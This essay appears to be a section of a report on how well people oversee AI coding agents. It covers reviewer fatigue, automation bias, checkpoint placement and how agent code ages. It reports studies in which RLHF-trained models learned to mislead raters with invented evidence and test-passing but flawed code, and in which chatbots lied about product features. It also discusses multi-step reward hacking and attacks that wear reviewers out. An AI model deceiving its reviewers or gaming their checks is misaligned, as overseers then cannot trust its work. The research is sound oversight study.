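Past approvals are evidence that an agent is safe only if the user would have noticed a dangerous action. Someone who approved all 50 actions without reading them knows that nothing visibly broke, but that is little evidence of whether an agent quietly copied data elsewhere. The same applies to checkpoints. After seven approvals without complaints, the billing reviewer may trust the agent more, but if the reviewer never compared the yen amounts, those approvals don't show that the agent handles currencies correctly. A team can test whether reviewers would notice such errors by planting known faults in the work and counting how many get caught.

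### Why people miss rare faults

People are more likely to miss a target when targets are rare. Wolfe and colleagues demonstrated this in 2005 with an experiment in which people missed 7% of targets when half of the searches contained one, and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Researchers have since found the same effect in searches for driving hazards, weapons in baggage and cancers in mammograms.

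People may miss very rare targets even more often. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a baggage-screening game with 78 kinds of illegal item. Players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

Psychologists use two quantities to describe such errors. Sensitivity, written d′, is how well a person can tell a target from everything else. The criterion, c, is how much evidence the person wants before reporting a target. If H is the share of targets the person reports, F is the share of harmless items they wrongly report, and z converts each share into standard deviations on a bell curve, then

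d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people required much more evidence before reporting one (a higher criterion), but their ability to tell targets from harmless items (their sensitivity) showed no reliable change.

If d′ stays at 3, the figures from 2005 imply that a reviewer who catches 93% of faults wrongly flags 6.4% of sound items, while one who catches 70% wrongly flags only 0.7%. In 1,000 items with ten faults, moving from the first criterion to the second lets about two more faults through and avoids about 56 false alarms. This is sensible if a missed fault does less harm than about 25 false alarms. The second criterion therefore suits checking a report for spelling mistakes, but not checking commands that could delete the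 billing records. A reviewer who switches between the two tasks all day may not adjust the criterion each time.

Caruso and colleagues found signs that small studies with dramatic results were more likely to be published, so the true shift is probably smaller than their average. The shift was larger when people learned after every search whether they had been right. Code reviewers rarely get such quick feedback, so their shift may be smaller. The experiments also involved looking for things in pictures, whereas code reviewers can miss a bug because they lack the knowledge to recognize it, such as that yen have no cents. A change of criterion would not help them catch it.

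Some remedies from this research take little effort. Caruso and colleagues cite experiments in which forcing people to wait before answering reduced the shift. In other experiments they cite, a short burst of frequent targets, with feedback, made people more willing to report targets, even after targets became rare again. This may be another reason to plant known faults among real work.

### How a machine's answer affects the reviewer

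An agent also assesses its own work for the reviewer. When the billing agent reports in its summary that all the totals match, the reviewer starts from that answer, which can lead to automation bias.

Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed the older research in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010). They treated automation bias and complacency (too little monitoring of a machine that usually works) as related problems of attention. People became complacent when they had several tasks at once and manual work competed with the machine for their attention. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) describes much the same conditions among developers, who oversee agents across several projects under time pressure.

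A radiology experiment shows how strong automation bias can be. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale of how suspicious they looked. Each mammogram came with a rating supposedly made by an AI system. The first ten of these ratings were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

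| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Part of each gap comes from correct suggestions helping the radiologists, so the table overstates the harm from wrong ones. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, also cautions against applying the figures directly to practice, because the AI was simulated. Even so, the most experienced radiologists, whose job was rating mammograms, misrated more than half of the images the AI had labelled wrongly.

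The bias can affect how closely people look as well as what they decide. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports a study in which the median share of cancers that readers found fell from 71% to 39% when the AI wrongly indicated no cancer. The readers also looked at those images less often and more briefly. A summary that says the totals match might similarly lead the billing reviewer to skip comparing them.

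Expertise offered more protection in a smaller study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*. Nine readers examined brain scans with and without AI, including scans where the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there. On those scans, inexperienced readers correctly reported no aneurysm 63% of the time without the AI and 23% with it. Very experienced readers were correct 63% of the time either way, but they contributed only 30 readings with the AI and 30 without, so the study could easily have missed a modest effect.

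### What happens to skill when agents do the work

In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described what she called an irony of automation. As Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi explain it in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), the more an automated system can do, the more its operators lose the skills and awareness they need to take over when it fails. Mitchell et al. argue that the same is happening to people who oversee AI agents.

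Together, the irony and the rare-target effect can cancel the benefit of a better agent. Suppose, in an invented example, that 100 episodes contain ten faults and the reviewer misses 30% of them, so three get through. A better agent then makes only five faults in 100 episodes, but the reviewer now expects fewer and misses 60% of them, so three still get through. The team would see a better agent and a higher approval rate, but its customers would get as many faults as before.

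A reviewer can lose track of how a particular project works quite quickly. The person who wrote the old billing system knows that it stores refunds as negative invoices. A reviewer who has only read summaries of six episodes may not know how the new system stores them, and may not notice when the seventh episode handles refunds incorrectly. Of the 21 experienced users of coding agents surveyed in *Hedwig* (2026), 12 worried about losing their understanding of their own code and 13 worried about subtle bugs that pass review.

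General programming skill also seems to matter. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, beginners fixed 17% of the hidden faults, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%. These figures are rough because the study included only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. People who often handed long tasks to AI agents were not detectably better at finding the agents' mistakes.

If using agents erodes programming skill, reviewers' catch rates should therefore fall over the years, but the evidence for that erosion is thinner. One of Dissanayake and colleagues' interviewees felt that their coding skills were getting rusty. Mitchell and colleagues cite research from several fields, including a study that found weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. They call this evidence initial, and it falls far short of showing that a programmer will miss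 a faulty refund rule.

Mitchell and colleagues also cite a study in which experienced developers relied on shortcuts, such as assuming that an agent would do what its plan said and that code was correct if it passed its tests. These shortcuts save time and may work in most cases, but they miss the kind of fault that Dissanayake and colleagues hid, which is wrong code that passes the checks.

### When approvals become training data

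Developers often train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards answers based on people's ratings. If the raters miss certain faults, answers with those faults get as much reward as correct ones. Training can then make a model's mistakes harder to see, even if nobody intended it to.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this with small models that are now several generations old. They trained one model to answer questions about long stories and argue for its answers, and another to write programs. They then paid people to judge the models' output from before and after training. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes for each question. Ten students had ten minutes for each program and could write and run their own tests.

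| Task | What training rewarded | Wrong answers people accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story questions | Arguments that earlier judges would probably accept | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Story questions | Answers that chatbot users would probably prefer | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | Passing the two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models barely became more accurate, but people approved their answers more often. On the story questions, the trained model invented or selectively quoted evidence. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read, passed the tests people thought to try, and contained fewer of the common errors they looked for. In a pilot study, raters wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, which is why Wen and colleagues used simple tests as the reward.

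Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll later examined the experiment's code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a post on ICLR Blogposts. They found that training had cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of the examples lacked the information needed to answer the question. The system that scored the answers did not receive the stories. The model could hardly learn to answer correctly under these conditions, so it is unsurprising that it learned to sound correct.

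Chandna and colleagues repeated one of the two story experiments with a newer model, the full stories and a few other changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had not improved in the original. When they shortened the stories again but kept the newer model, accuracy hardly rose above chance, but it no longer fell as the reward went up. The original result seems to depend on details of the set-up. They did not repeat the part with human raters, so they didn't directly test whether people would still accept more wrong answers.

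The programming result is less clearly undermined. Training cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of the programs, which may have pushed the model towards dense, unreadable code. But the reward imitated a hurried reviewer fairly well, matching people's verdicts almost as well as those people matched each other. Chandna and colleagues did not rerun this experiment. They accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead, and doubt only that Wen and colleagues measured how strong that incentive is in normal training.

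That incentive would affect the billing project if the agent's developer used reviewers' decisions to train its next model. Mitchell and colleagues warn of a feedback loop in which training reinforces the effects of weak oversight. A reviewer who always compares the totals but never checks the currencies would reward agents for getting the totals right, and would approve the yen error just as they approve correct work.

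## Can adding checkpoints make a system less safe?

Extra checkpoints can make a system less safe if reviewing harmless items uses up attention needed later for a dangerous one. Simple models show how this could happen, but nobody knows how large the effect is in people who review agents' work. In these models, human reviews are best placed where a mistake would be hardest to undo, which a team can do only if it can identify those points in advance.

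The calculation of the best episode length assumed that a reviewer's catch rate stays the same however many reviews there are. On that assumption, an unnecessary review wastes time but never causes the reviewer to miss a fault. If all reviews share the same limited attention, reviewing a harmless item also lowers the chance of catching a dangerous one afterwards.

### A model of a tiring reviewer

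Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, studied a guard, a program that decides whether to allow each agent action or send it to a person. The guard gives every action a risk score from 0 to 100 and sends those above a threshold to the reviewer. Turan wrote the reviewer's chance of stopping a dangerous action as

r(ℓ) = max(r_min, 1 − slope × max(0, ℓ − C))

Here ℓ is the number of actions the reviewer has seen so far and C is the number they can review before tiring. The slope is how much reliability falls with each review after that, and r_min is the lowest reliability can go. Turan set the slope to 0.02 and r_min to 0.2. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous action up to the 25th review, half of them at the 50th, and one in five from the 65th onwards.

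Turan ran this reviewer on 125 actions of a coding agent, mostly chosen to be hard to judge. Turan had labelled 42 of them safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as ones to block. If the guard sends the reviewer too few actions, it lets dangerous ones through itself. If it sends too many, the tired reviewer approves them. The safest setting lies in between:

| Reviewer's capacity | Share of actions sent at the safest setting | Dangerous actions that get through there | Dangerous actions that get through when the reviewer sees everything |
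|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

A graph of safety against the share of actions reviewed therefore looks like an upside-down U. But Turan assumed the fatigue rather than measured it, so the shape follows from the formula. When Turan left fatigue out and counted a missed action of the worst kind as 50 times as bad as a false alarm, the best policy was to send the reviewer almost every action.

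The labels are also limited because they are one person's judgments, and two thirds of the actions are labeled dangerous, far more than in ordinary work. The dangerous actions include 52 that only needed approval, such as installing a software package. A reviewer could properly approve many of these, but the simulation can count the approval as a miss.

The formula also assumes that the reviewer starts out perfect, but Anthropic's testers were far from perfect even early in a session. The assumed decline is more plausible. With a capacity of 25, reliability has fallen 70% by the 60th review. That is close to the gap between Anthropic's testers early in a session and those who had already gone through 50 or more prompts, though the match may be a coincidence.

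Turan credits the idea of modelling fatigue to Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (*Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, 2026). They trained a program to divide images between an AI classifier and a person, whose accuracy rises briefly during a warm-up and then falls. Dividing the images gave better results than giving all of them to either one, but Zhang and colleagues also simulated the person.

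Attackers can also exploit reviewer fatigue by surrounding one malicious action with harmless ones. In Turan's simulation, a guard that sent 88% of harmless actions to the reviewer let the malicious one through 40% of the time after 50 harmless actions. A guard that sent only 26% did not begin to fail until there were about 100. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes work at Google DeepMind that anticipates attacks designed to wear reviewers out in this way.

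### A day with 100 actions

Suppose the billing agent takes 100 reviewable actions a day, and the reviewer's accuracy follows Turan's formula with a capacity of 25. If the reviewer sees all 100 and the dangerous ones are spread evenly through the day, the reviewer catches every dangerous action in the first 25 reviews, an average of 59% in the next 40 and 20% in the last 35, or about 56% overall.

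If the reviewer sees only 40, reliability averages 94%. If those 40 are the riskiest and contain 80% of the danger, the reviewer catches 0.80 × 0.94, or about 75% of it. A random 40 would contain only 40% of the danger, and the reviewer would catch about 38%. The gain therefore comes entirely from the sorting, and the chosen 40 must contain at least 59% of the danger to beat reviewing everything.

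Fatigue isn't necessary for this result. Suppose instead that the reviewer never tires but has only an hour, divides it equally, and has a 50% chance of spotting a danger after one minute on an action. If each further minute catches half of what remains, as in the formula Huang and colleagues use for checking effort, the policies come out in the same order:

| Actions reviewed | Caught by a tiring reviewer | Caught in one fixed hour |
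|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 56% | 34% |
| The 40 riskiest, with 80% of the danger | 75% | 52% |
| 40 at random | 38% | 26% |

The fatigue formula also implies that reviewing one extra harmless action at the start of the day moves every later action back a place and makes 40 of them two percentage points less likely to get a proper review, a total loss of 0.8 of a review. An early review is therefore worth doing only if its action is at least 80% as likely to be dangerous as the average of those 40, which will rarely be true of an action that only reads a file.

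The order of the reviews also matters, because reviewing an action can only tire the reviewer for the actions that come after it. If the reviewer checked all 100 actions, starting with the 40 riskiest, the catch rate would be 81%, which is higher than if they stopped after those 40. A reviewer can't choose the order of permission prompts, which appear whenever the agent is about to act. At a review checkpoint the work is finished, so the reviewer can check the currency conversion before the renamed files.

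### What happened when people saw fewer prompts

An experiment in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) gives a reason for caution. In it, 113 people with no professional software background supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass, went beyond what the user had asked for.

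| How the system handled permissions | Prompts per person | Unrequested actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The person decided on every action | 18.0 | 59.6% |
| A model allowed some actions and asked about the rest | 10.0 | 53.9% |
| The person set rules in advance: allow, ask or never | 10.9 | 39.6% |

The model triggered prompts for all seven unrequested actions, so the second group saw the same seven prompts with eight fewer harmless ones, but didn't block more of the unrequested actions. Eighteen prompts may be too few to tire anyone, and Turan's reviewer with a capacity of 25 wouldn't be tired yet, so the result doesn't contradict Turan's model. It does suggest that when there are few prompts, removing some improves safety only a little.

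People who set their own rules did worst, mainly because they chose "ask" for 81% of the rules and then approved two thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. People who decided on every action approved 40% of the unrequested ones. People who chose "never" for an action weren't asked about it, so the remaining answers came from more permissive people, but the group also blocked less overall. Some approvals may have been sincere, since nearly everyone was happy for the assistant to call the airport and confirm the flight.

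Too many prompts can also lead people to turn them all off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and users' files, and found that automatic approval contributed to 80 of them. Some users had accepted that risk to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session. The reports don't show how common this is, or whether those users would have stopped the damage by reading each prompt. But if an added checkpoint leads someone to turn off all the prompts, it removes the protection of the other checkpoints as well as using up some of the reviewer's attention.

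### Where to spend the reviews

The arithmetic favours stopping for a person where delay would make a mistake much more expensive. In the billing project, there are three such places:

- Before an action that nobody can undo, such as emailing customers or deleting the old database.
- Before the agent crosses a boundary of authority, for example when it has been working on a copy of the records and asks for the password to the live ones. A mistake can then do damage that the original task didn't allow for.
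- When a decision fixes the design for later work, such as how the new tables store currencies.

The rest can wait for the end of the episode, when the reviewer looks at related changes together. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that an agent finish a logical unit of work and then show all its changes at once. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) describes IsolateGPT, which bundles related actions into one decision but still lets the user see each of them.

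Batching can also reveal dangers that are hidden when a reviewer sees one prompt at a time. Turan gives the example of an agent that reads a secret, writes it to a public file and then publishes the file. Each step may look ordinary alone, but a reviewer who sees all three can recognise the leak, though the agent must be stopped before publication to prevent it.

Batching changes saves attention only if the reviewer can judge the batch as a whole. A reviewer may be able to check sixty renamed variables at a glance, but sixty unrelated changes still need sixty judgments, and the reviewer is less likely to make them when one approval covers the whole batch.

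### What official and industry guidance recommends

Published guidance is mostly consistent with the first of these rules. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance from several national cybersecurity agencies, recommends human approval where errors are costly or hard to reverse, such as system resets and the deletion of critical records. It also says that designers or operators, not the agent, should decide when approval is necessary.

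The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) from IMDA, Singapore's regulator for media and digital technology, adds unusual behaviour to the list, such as an agent using a database outside its normal work. That comes close to a boundary of authority. The framework also describes the technology company Tencent's coding agent, which can read files freely but needs approval to edit them. One approval lasts for the session, but the user must approve again if a command of an already approved kind looks suspicious.

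Amazon Web Services (AWS) warns that sending every action to a person produces rubber-stamping, but its advice varies. *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* lets medium-risk actions go ahead while the system notifies an operator. *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* calls for one reviewer's approval even for low-risk changes. Most of a coding agent's actions are low-risk changes, so a team that followed the second document literally could recreate the flood of approval prompts that AWS warns about. The second document does allow standing approvals for routine operations, if each one covers only a specific command or resource.

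The guidance covers design choices less fully. It generally sorts actions by impact and reversibility, and by those criteria creating a badly designed table in a test database looks harmless. A team relying on such a list would probably have to add design decisions itself.

Few of these documents limit how much one person reviews. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, recommends setting a maximum load per reviewer for each level of risk. When the queue exceeds that maximum, the organisation has to slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or add reviewers. This recommendation follows most directly from the idea of a shared budget, although the report doesn't specify the maximum.

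### When the sorting is wrong

Sorting has to happen before anyone has examined the action, so it can miss the dangers nobody expected. To catch every dangerous action, Turan's guard had to send the reviewer nearly all the safe ones too. A stronger model did only slightly better. The actions were deliberately difficult, so a guard would probably do better on ordinary work.

Yan tested a simpler kind of sorting, in which a language model read the descriptions of 120 software tools and labelled what each could do. When Yan simulated blocking one category, such as deletion, 14% of the tools that belonged in it got through. Asking a person whenever the model was unsure cut this to 11%. The model had labelled the remaining tools wrongly but confidently.

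One precaution is to make human review the default. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes systems that first block forbidden actions, then allow those on a low-risk list, and send everything else to a person. An unfamiliar action therefore reaches the reviewer unless it resembles something on the low-risk list. AWS also advises against letting a language model make the final classification if it reads the same untrusted text as the agent, because an attacker could write text that causes the model to classify an unsafe action as safe.

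People also disagree about what is risky. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 56% would never give an agent full administrator access to a machine, and 23% would never let it delete files. The same person may answer differently at work and at home. A single company-wide risk score will therefore seem too lax to some reviewers and too strict to others.

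To measure disagreement between reviewers, Turan told three versions of a language model to act as cautious, pragmatic and strict reviewers. Their agreement was 0.52 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The pragmatic version called 87 of the 125 actions safe, and the cautious one called 45 safe. These differences partly reflect the roles Turan assigned, so the results don't show how much human reviewers would disagree.

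Yan's three human annotators agreed much more, at 0.89 on the same scale, when judging whether a tool handled sensitive data and whether it affected other people, money or the physical world. They used only written descriptions and shared definitions, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. But people probably agree more easily that a command sends an email than that sending it is too dangerous. A team can therefore write rules about what an action does and decide once which kinds of action need human review.

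### More reviewers, and a look at what they skip

Adding reviewers is another way to stay within the budget. In the example with 100 actions, two fresh reviewers who took 50 each would catch 87% of the dangerous ones without any sorting, compared with 75% for one reviewer who checked only the 40 riskiest. Four reviewers with 25 each would catch them all, since the formula assumes that a fresh reviewer is perfect.

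Each extra reviewer has to learn how the billing project works and may miss the same errors as the first reviewer. Mitchell and colleagues suggest moving people between tasks, sharing long reviews across shifts and enforcing breaks. Breaks help only if attention recovers quickly. Zhang and colleagues assume that it recovers overnight but hardly at all within a session. If they are right, changing reviewers would work better than giving the same reviewer a short break.

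Any policy that skips some actions also leaves mistakes in those actions undetected. If nobody looks at the 60 low-risk actions, the team can't learn that it has sorted them wrongly, and an attacker who knows the rules can aim for that category. Checking a random sample partly fixes this. Suppose the agent takes one dangerous action a day among those 60, and the reviewer checks five of them at random after finishing the 40 riskiest. By then, the reviewer catches about 64% of the dangerous actions they check. Over 20 working days, the reviewer has roughly a two in three chance of catching at least one of the 20 dangerous actions, but on average 19 still get through.

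The sample therefore works more as an alarm than as protection. Finding one dangerous action is a good reason to return that kind of action to full review. Finding none for a month is weak evidence that the category is safe, particularly if dangerous actions occur much less than once a day.

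## Which consequences does a checkpoint review miss?

Even an attentive reviewer with plenty of time will miss consequences that don't exist yet, or that fall on people who take no part in the review. Researchers disagree about how common such consequences are. Some find that agents' code deteriorates or keeps its faults for months, while others find that it lasts as well as code written by people. Reviewers could judge the work more accurately by waiting to see how it turns out, but rewarding the agent for that outcome gives it a reason to plan beyond the checkpoint.

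### What the reviewer can't see yet

Some faults don't show until a later event. Suppose a billing customer pays €100 a year in twelve instalments. The new system rounds each one to €8.33, which is correct to the cent, but the twelve add up to €99.96. The old system added the missing four cents to the December invoice, but the agent didn't copy that rule. The trial run uses March's invoices, so every total matches. The fault appears when the company closes its books at the end of the year.

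*Debt Behind the AI Boom* (Liu, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) describes a real fault of this sort in Firecrawl, a popular open-source project. The coding agent Devin wrote a function that used an undefined value. The program failed only when somebody called that function, and the maintainer fixed it after 42 days. Ordinary checking software can't detect the four cents, but it can find an undefined value without running the code, so a reviewer could have caught this mistake on the first day.

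Other harms come from steps that are acceptable one at a time. In the second billing episode, the agent keeps the records of customers who have closed their accounts, because it needs them for testing. In the sixth, it builds a tool that lets support staff search every record. Staff can now see former customers' details that they should no longer see. An agent could combine steps like these on purpose, as in multi-step reward hacking, but they can also combine by accident. To notice the problem, the reviewer of the sixth episode has to remember that the agent kept those records in the second.

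A third group of consequences falls on people outside the project. Suppose the new system writes invoice numbers in a new format. The company's own programs can read it, but several hundred customers have accounting software that can read only the old one, and they must each repair their software. The reviewer has no tests for other companies' software, and the repairs never appear in the project's budget.

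A team can also lose its understanding of a system even if every approval was correct. After eight episodes, people have approved every part of a system that none of them designed. He and colleagues cite research in which AI-generated code weakened developers' ownership and understanding, which the researcher Storey calls cognitive and intent debt. The team may not notice the loss until somebody has to change the system.

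### Does agents' code get worse over time?

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens when agents keep building on their own work. It contains 36 programming problems, each with three to eight steps. At every step, the agent receives the code from the step before and a new feature to add, but no record of earlier conversations. This set-up resembles a chain of agent episodes without a reviewer. In one problem, the agent builds a tool that searches Python files, then has to support other languages and more complicated searches. An agent that wrote the first version for Python alone must rewrite much of it later.

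One of their measures is structural erosion, the share of a program's complexity that sits in its most tangled functions. They first give each function a mass:

mass = number of independent paths through the function × √(lines of code)

Erosion is the share of a program's total mass that is in functions with more than ten paths. For example, a function with four paths and 25 lines has a mass of 20, and one with 12 paths and 100 lines has a mass of 120. A program made of these two functions has an erosion of 120/140, or 86%.

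Erosion rose in 77% of the runs, and the share of redundant code rose in 75.5%. The average cost of a step more than doubled from the first to the last, though later steps may simply have been harder. With three models, Orlanski and colleagues also tried telling the agents to avoid common kinds of bad code, which cut erosion by 34% to 58%. The code started out cleaner but mostly kept deteriorating at about the same speed.

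In a comparison set of 473 Python projects on GitHub, erosion averaged 0.34, against 0.68 for the agents, and it rose over time in 53% of the projects. The comparison is rough because the agents' programs were small and new, while the GitHub projects had maintainers with time to clean up. The results are also imperfect evidence of harm from steps that each look acceptable, because even the best model, GPT-5.5, passed every test on only 14.8% of the steps. A reviewer with those tests would have sent most of the work back. GPT-5.5 also had the lowest erosion of the 15 models, and newer models may do better.

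Liu and colleagues ran automatic checkers on code from 6,299 GitHub projects, before and after each of 302,579 changes that carried an AI tool's signature. The AI tools had introduced 484,366 problems. About 89% were code smells, which make code harder to maintain but don't break it. Of the problems that Liu and colleagues could track, 22.7% were still in the project's latest version.

The share of these problems that survived was 22.8% for those more than nine months old and 21.3% for those less than three months old. If people kept finding and fixing them at a steady rate, fewer of the older ones would survive. Most of the problems that disappear therefore probably do so early, through a fix or because somebody replaces the code, and the rest tend to stay. This is only a likely reading, because the age groups come from different projects and tools.

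The same AI tools fixed slightly more code smells than they introduced, but introduced about one and a half times as many security problems as they fixed. Liu and colleagues had no human-written changes for comparison, so we can't conclude from their figures that agents' code ages worse than people's.

*Echoes of AI* (2025), a controlled experiment by Borg, Hewett and colleagues, found no penalty for developers who inherited code written with an AI assistant. It had 151 participants, 95% of them professional developers. The first group added a feature to a web application, some with an AI assistant and some without. The assistant cut the median working time by 30.7%. The researchers then gave each solution at random to new developers, who extended it without AI. These developers took about as long, and wrote code of about the same quality, whether or not the code they inherited had been written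 with AI.

Borg and colleagues ran the experiment in late 2024, when most people used AI to write code alongside them and rarely handed it whole tasks. The experiment also covered only one handover, while the billing project has seven between episodes, so any effect that builds up over many steps would have had little time to appear. Borg and colleagues name bloated code and cognitive debt as risks for future studies to examine.

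Researchers who follow agents' code after people accept it have found conflicting results. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) summarises several of them. Popescu and colleagues found that human-written lines lasted longer than lines from any agent they studied. Kraishan found that people changed some agents' code less often than human code. Xia and Miller found that human and agent code lasted about equally long, but that agent code had a 49% higher rate of changes that fix defects.

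Rahman and colleagues analysed the same 854,139 lines of code in 88 ways to find out how much the method matters. Code from agents that a developer supervises, mostly GitHub's Copilot, lasted longer than human code in more of these analyses than chance would explain. Devin works with less supervision, and in 15 of 22 comparisons across projects, people or agents changed its code sooner than human code. But those comparisons treated every line as independent, although one edit often changes many lines in the same project. After a correction for this, only three of the 22 still showed a difference, no more than chance would produce. The finding about extra fixes also depended on which changes the researchers counted as fixes.

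A line of code may survive because it works, because people are afraid to change it, or because nobody has noticed what it does, so its survival doesn't necessarily mean it's good.

Many of these studies also stop too early to catch slow faults. Popescu and colleagues followed code for three weeks and Kraishan for 90 days. *Will It Survive?* (2026) cites another study in which a fix followed 3.68% of agents' pull requests within 30 days, a higher rate than for people's pull requests. But a 30-day window would miss almost any fault that appears only at the end of the year. The flat revert rate at the company He and colleagues studied has a similar weakness.

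*AI Writes Code, Humans Pay the Debt* (Coppola, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) describes a plan for a longer comparison. Agents will redo fixes that people made before 2021, and the researchers will compare how quickly technical debt (shortcuts that make later changes harder) builds up from release to release. Despite its title, the paper has no results yet. For now, there is fairly good evidence that agents' code deteriorates when they build on it unsupervised, but little evidence that the agent code people accept into real projects ages worse than code people write themselves.

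### Why a forecast is weaker than a result

A reviewer at a checkpoint has to predict consequences instead of observing them. Suppose one table design is worth 10 points to the company and another is worth 7, and the reviewer's estimate of each is typically off by 3 points in either direction. The reviewer will then prefer the worse design about one time in four. These random errors mostly cancel out over thousands of reviews, so training on the reviewer's scores would still favour the better design.

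More reviews won't correct an error that comes from something reviewers never consider. Suppose the second design is worth less because it breaks customers' accounting software. If reviewers never think about that software, they will give both designs 10 points every time. Waiting for the result will reveal the problem, provided that somebody records the customers' complaints.

Carlsmith pointed out that training on such forecasts can therefore reward quite different long-term goals equally. In the billing project, an agent that wants the system to serve customers for years might earn the same approvals as one that wants the company to keep depending on the agent's design. Carlsmith also worries that a developer who wants a model to pursue a long-term goal honestly, and counts on that honesty to prevent scheming, may be unable to tell whether the model learned the honest version of the goal.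 Carlsmith infers that noisy forecasts make it easier to instil a dangerous goal by accident, but has no measurements of how often this would happen.

An agent can also influence the forecast through its own account of the work. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied this in *RLHS*, using chatbots that advised shoppers. The chatbot could see the price and features of three products, while the shopper had to ask about them. In ordinary training, a rater scored the conversation as soon as it ended. In hindsight simulation, the rater first saw a simulated outcome, such as whether the television the shopper bought had the resolution they needed. Another language model played the shoppers and raters during training.

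Liang and colleagues scored the real benefit to the shopper as 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying something unsuitable. For a suitable product, the score was the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid, so a €500 purchase would score 0.8 if the cheapest suitable product cost €400. As training on immediate ratings continued, satisfaction rose while the real benefit fell below zero. In one example, the chatbot claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did.

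The researchers then tested both kinds of chatbot on 200 people in ten shopping scenarios. Participants rated the chatbot after deciding, and again after buyers learned whether the product met their needs:

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after simulated outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating before the outcome (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Average rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
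| Real benefit | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate (based on buyers returning the product) | 64% | 23% |

People rated the two chatbots almost equally until they learned what they had bought. A billing reviewer who reads a persuasive summary is in much the same position. But the models were small and are now old, and the outcomes were simple facts about a product. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may not be enough for processes with many stages, and a database migration has many stages.

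### Should results count towards the agent's reward?

Using results as rewards corrects the reviewer's forecast, but it also extends the time over which training rewards the agent's actions. This can bring back hacks that take several steps, as MONA's loan experiment showed.

In reply to Liang and colleagues, Farquhar and colleagues argue that hindsight feedback addresses flattery, which an agent can do in one step, but can encourage hacks that take several steps. For future systems much more capable than people, they consider it safer to keep outcomes out of the reward. They would deal with flattery in other ways, such as scalable oversight (methods that help people judge work they couldn't judge alone).

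The two experiments differ in who acts after the agent. In the shopping study, once the customer had chosen, the result depended on fixed facts about the product. A model that hadn't seen the chatbot's claims simulated the outcome, so lying about the outcome couldn't improve it. In a migration, other agents continue the work, so the first agent can gain by steering them.

The billing company could therefore simulate a year of invoices without any later agent taking part. The reviewer would choose the invoices and compare the totals with the old system, using a check that the agent didn't write. This would reveal the four cents before approval and give no advantage to the rigged table design from the MONA example. If the developer used the result as a reward, the agent might still learn to tailor its work to that simulated year, so the reviewer should vary the invoices. The simulation would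 also miss the customers' broken accounting software unless somebody thought to include it.

How strictly to exclude results depends on which mistake is worse. A reviewer who approves the missing four cents causes a small, repairable loss. An agent that learns to prepare hacks over eight episodes could do more damage and be harder to detect. Better information about results may justify the longer horizon while people can still understand an agent's strategies and correct its hacks, but this justification weakens as the strategies become harder to understand.

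### Learning from results without rewarding the agent

A company can also use results to correct its reviewers without changing the agent's reward. When the four cents turn up in January, the billing team adds a simulated year to its review procedure and shows the reviewer what the March test missed, but does not lower the score of the episode that caused the fault. The next agent's reward then depends on a better-informed forecast, but still not on what happens after its handoff. Such feedback seems to help people, since participants in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues caught more hidden faults after seeing the results of their earlier solutions.

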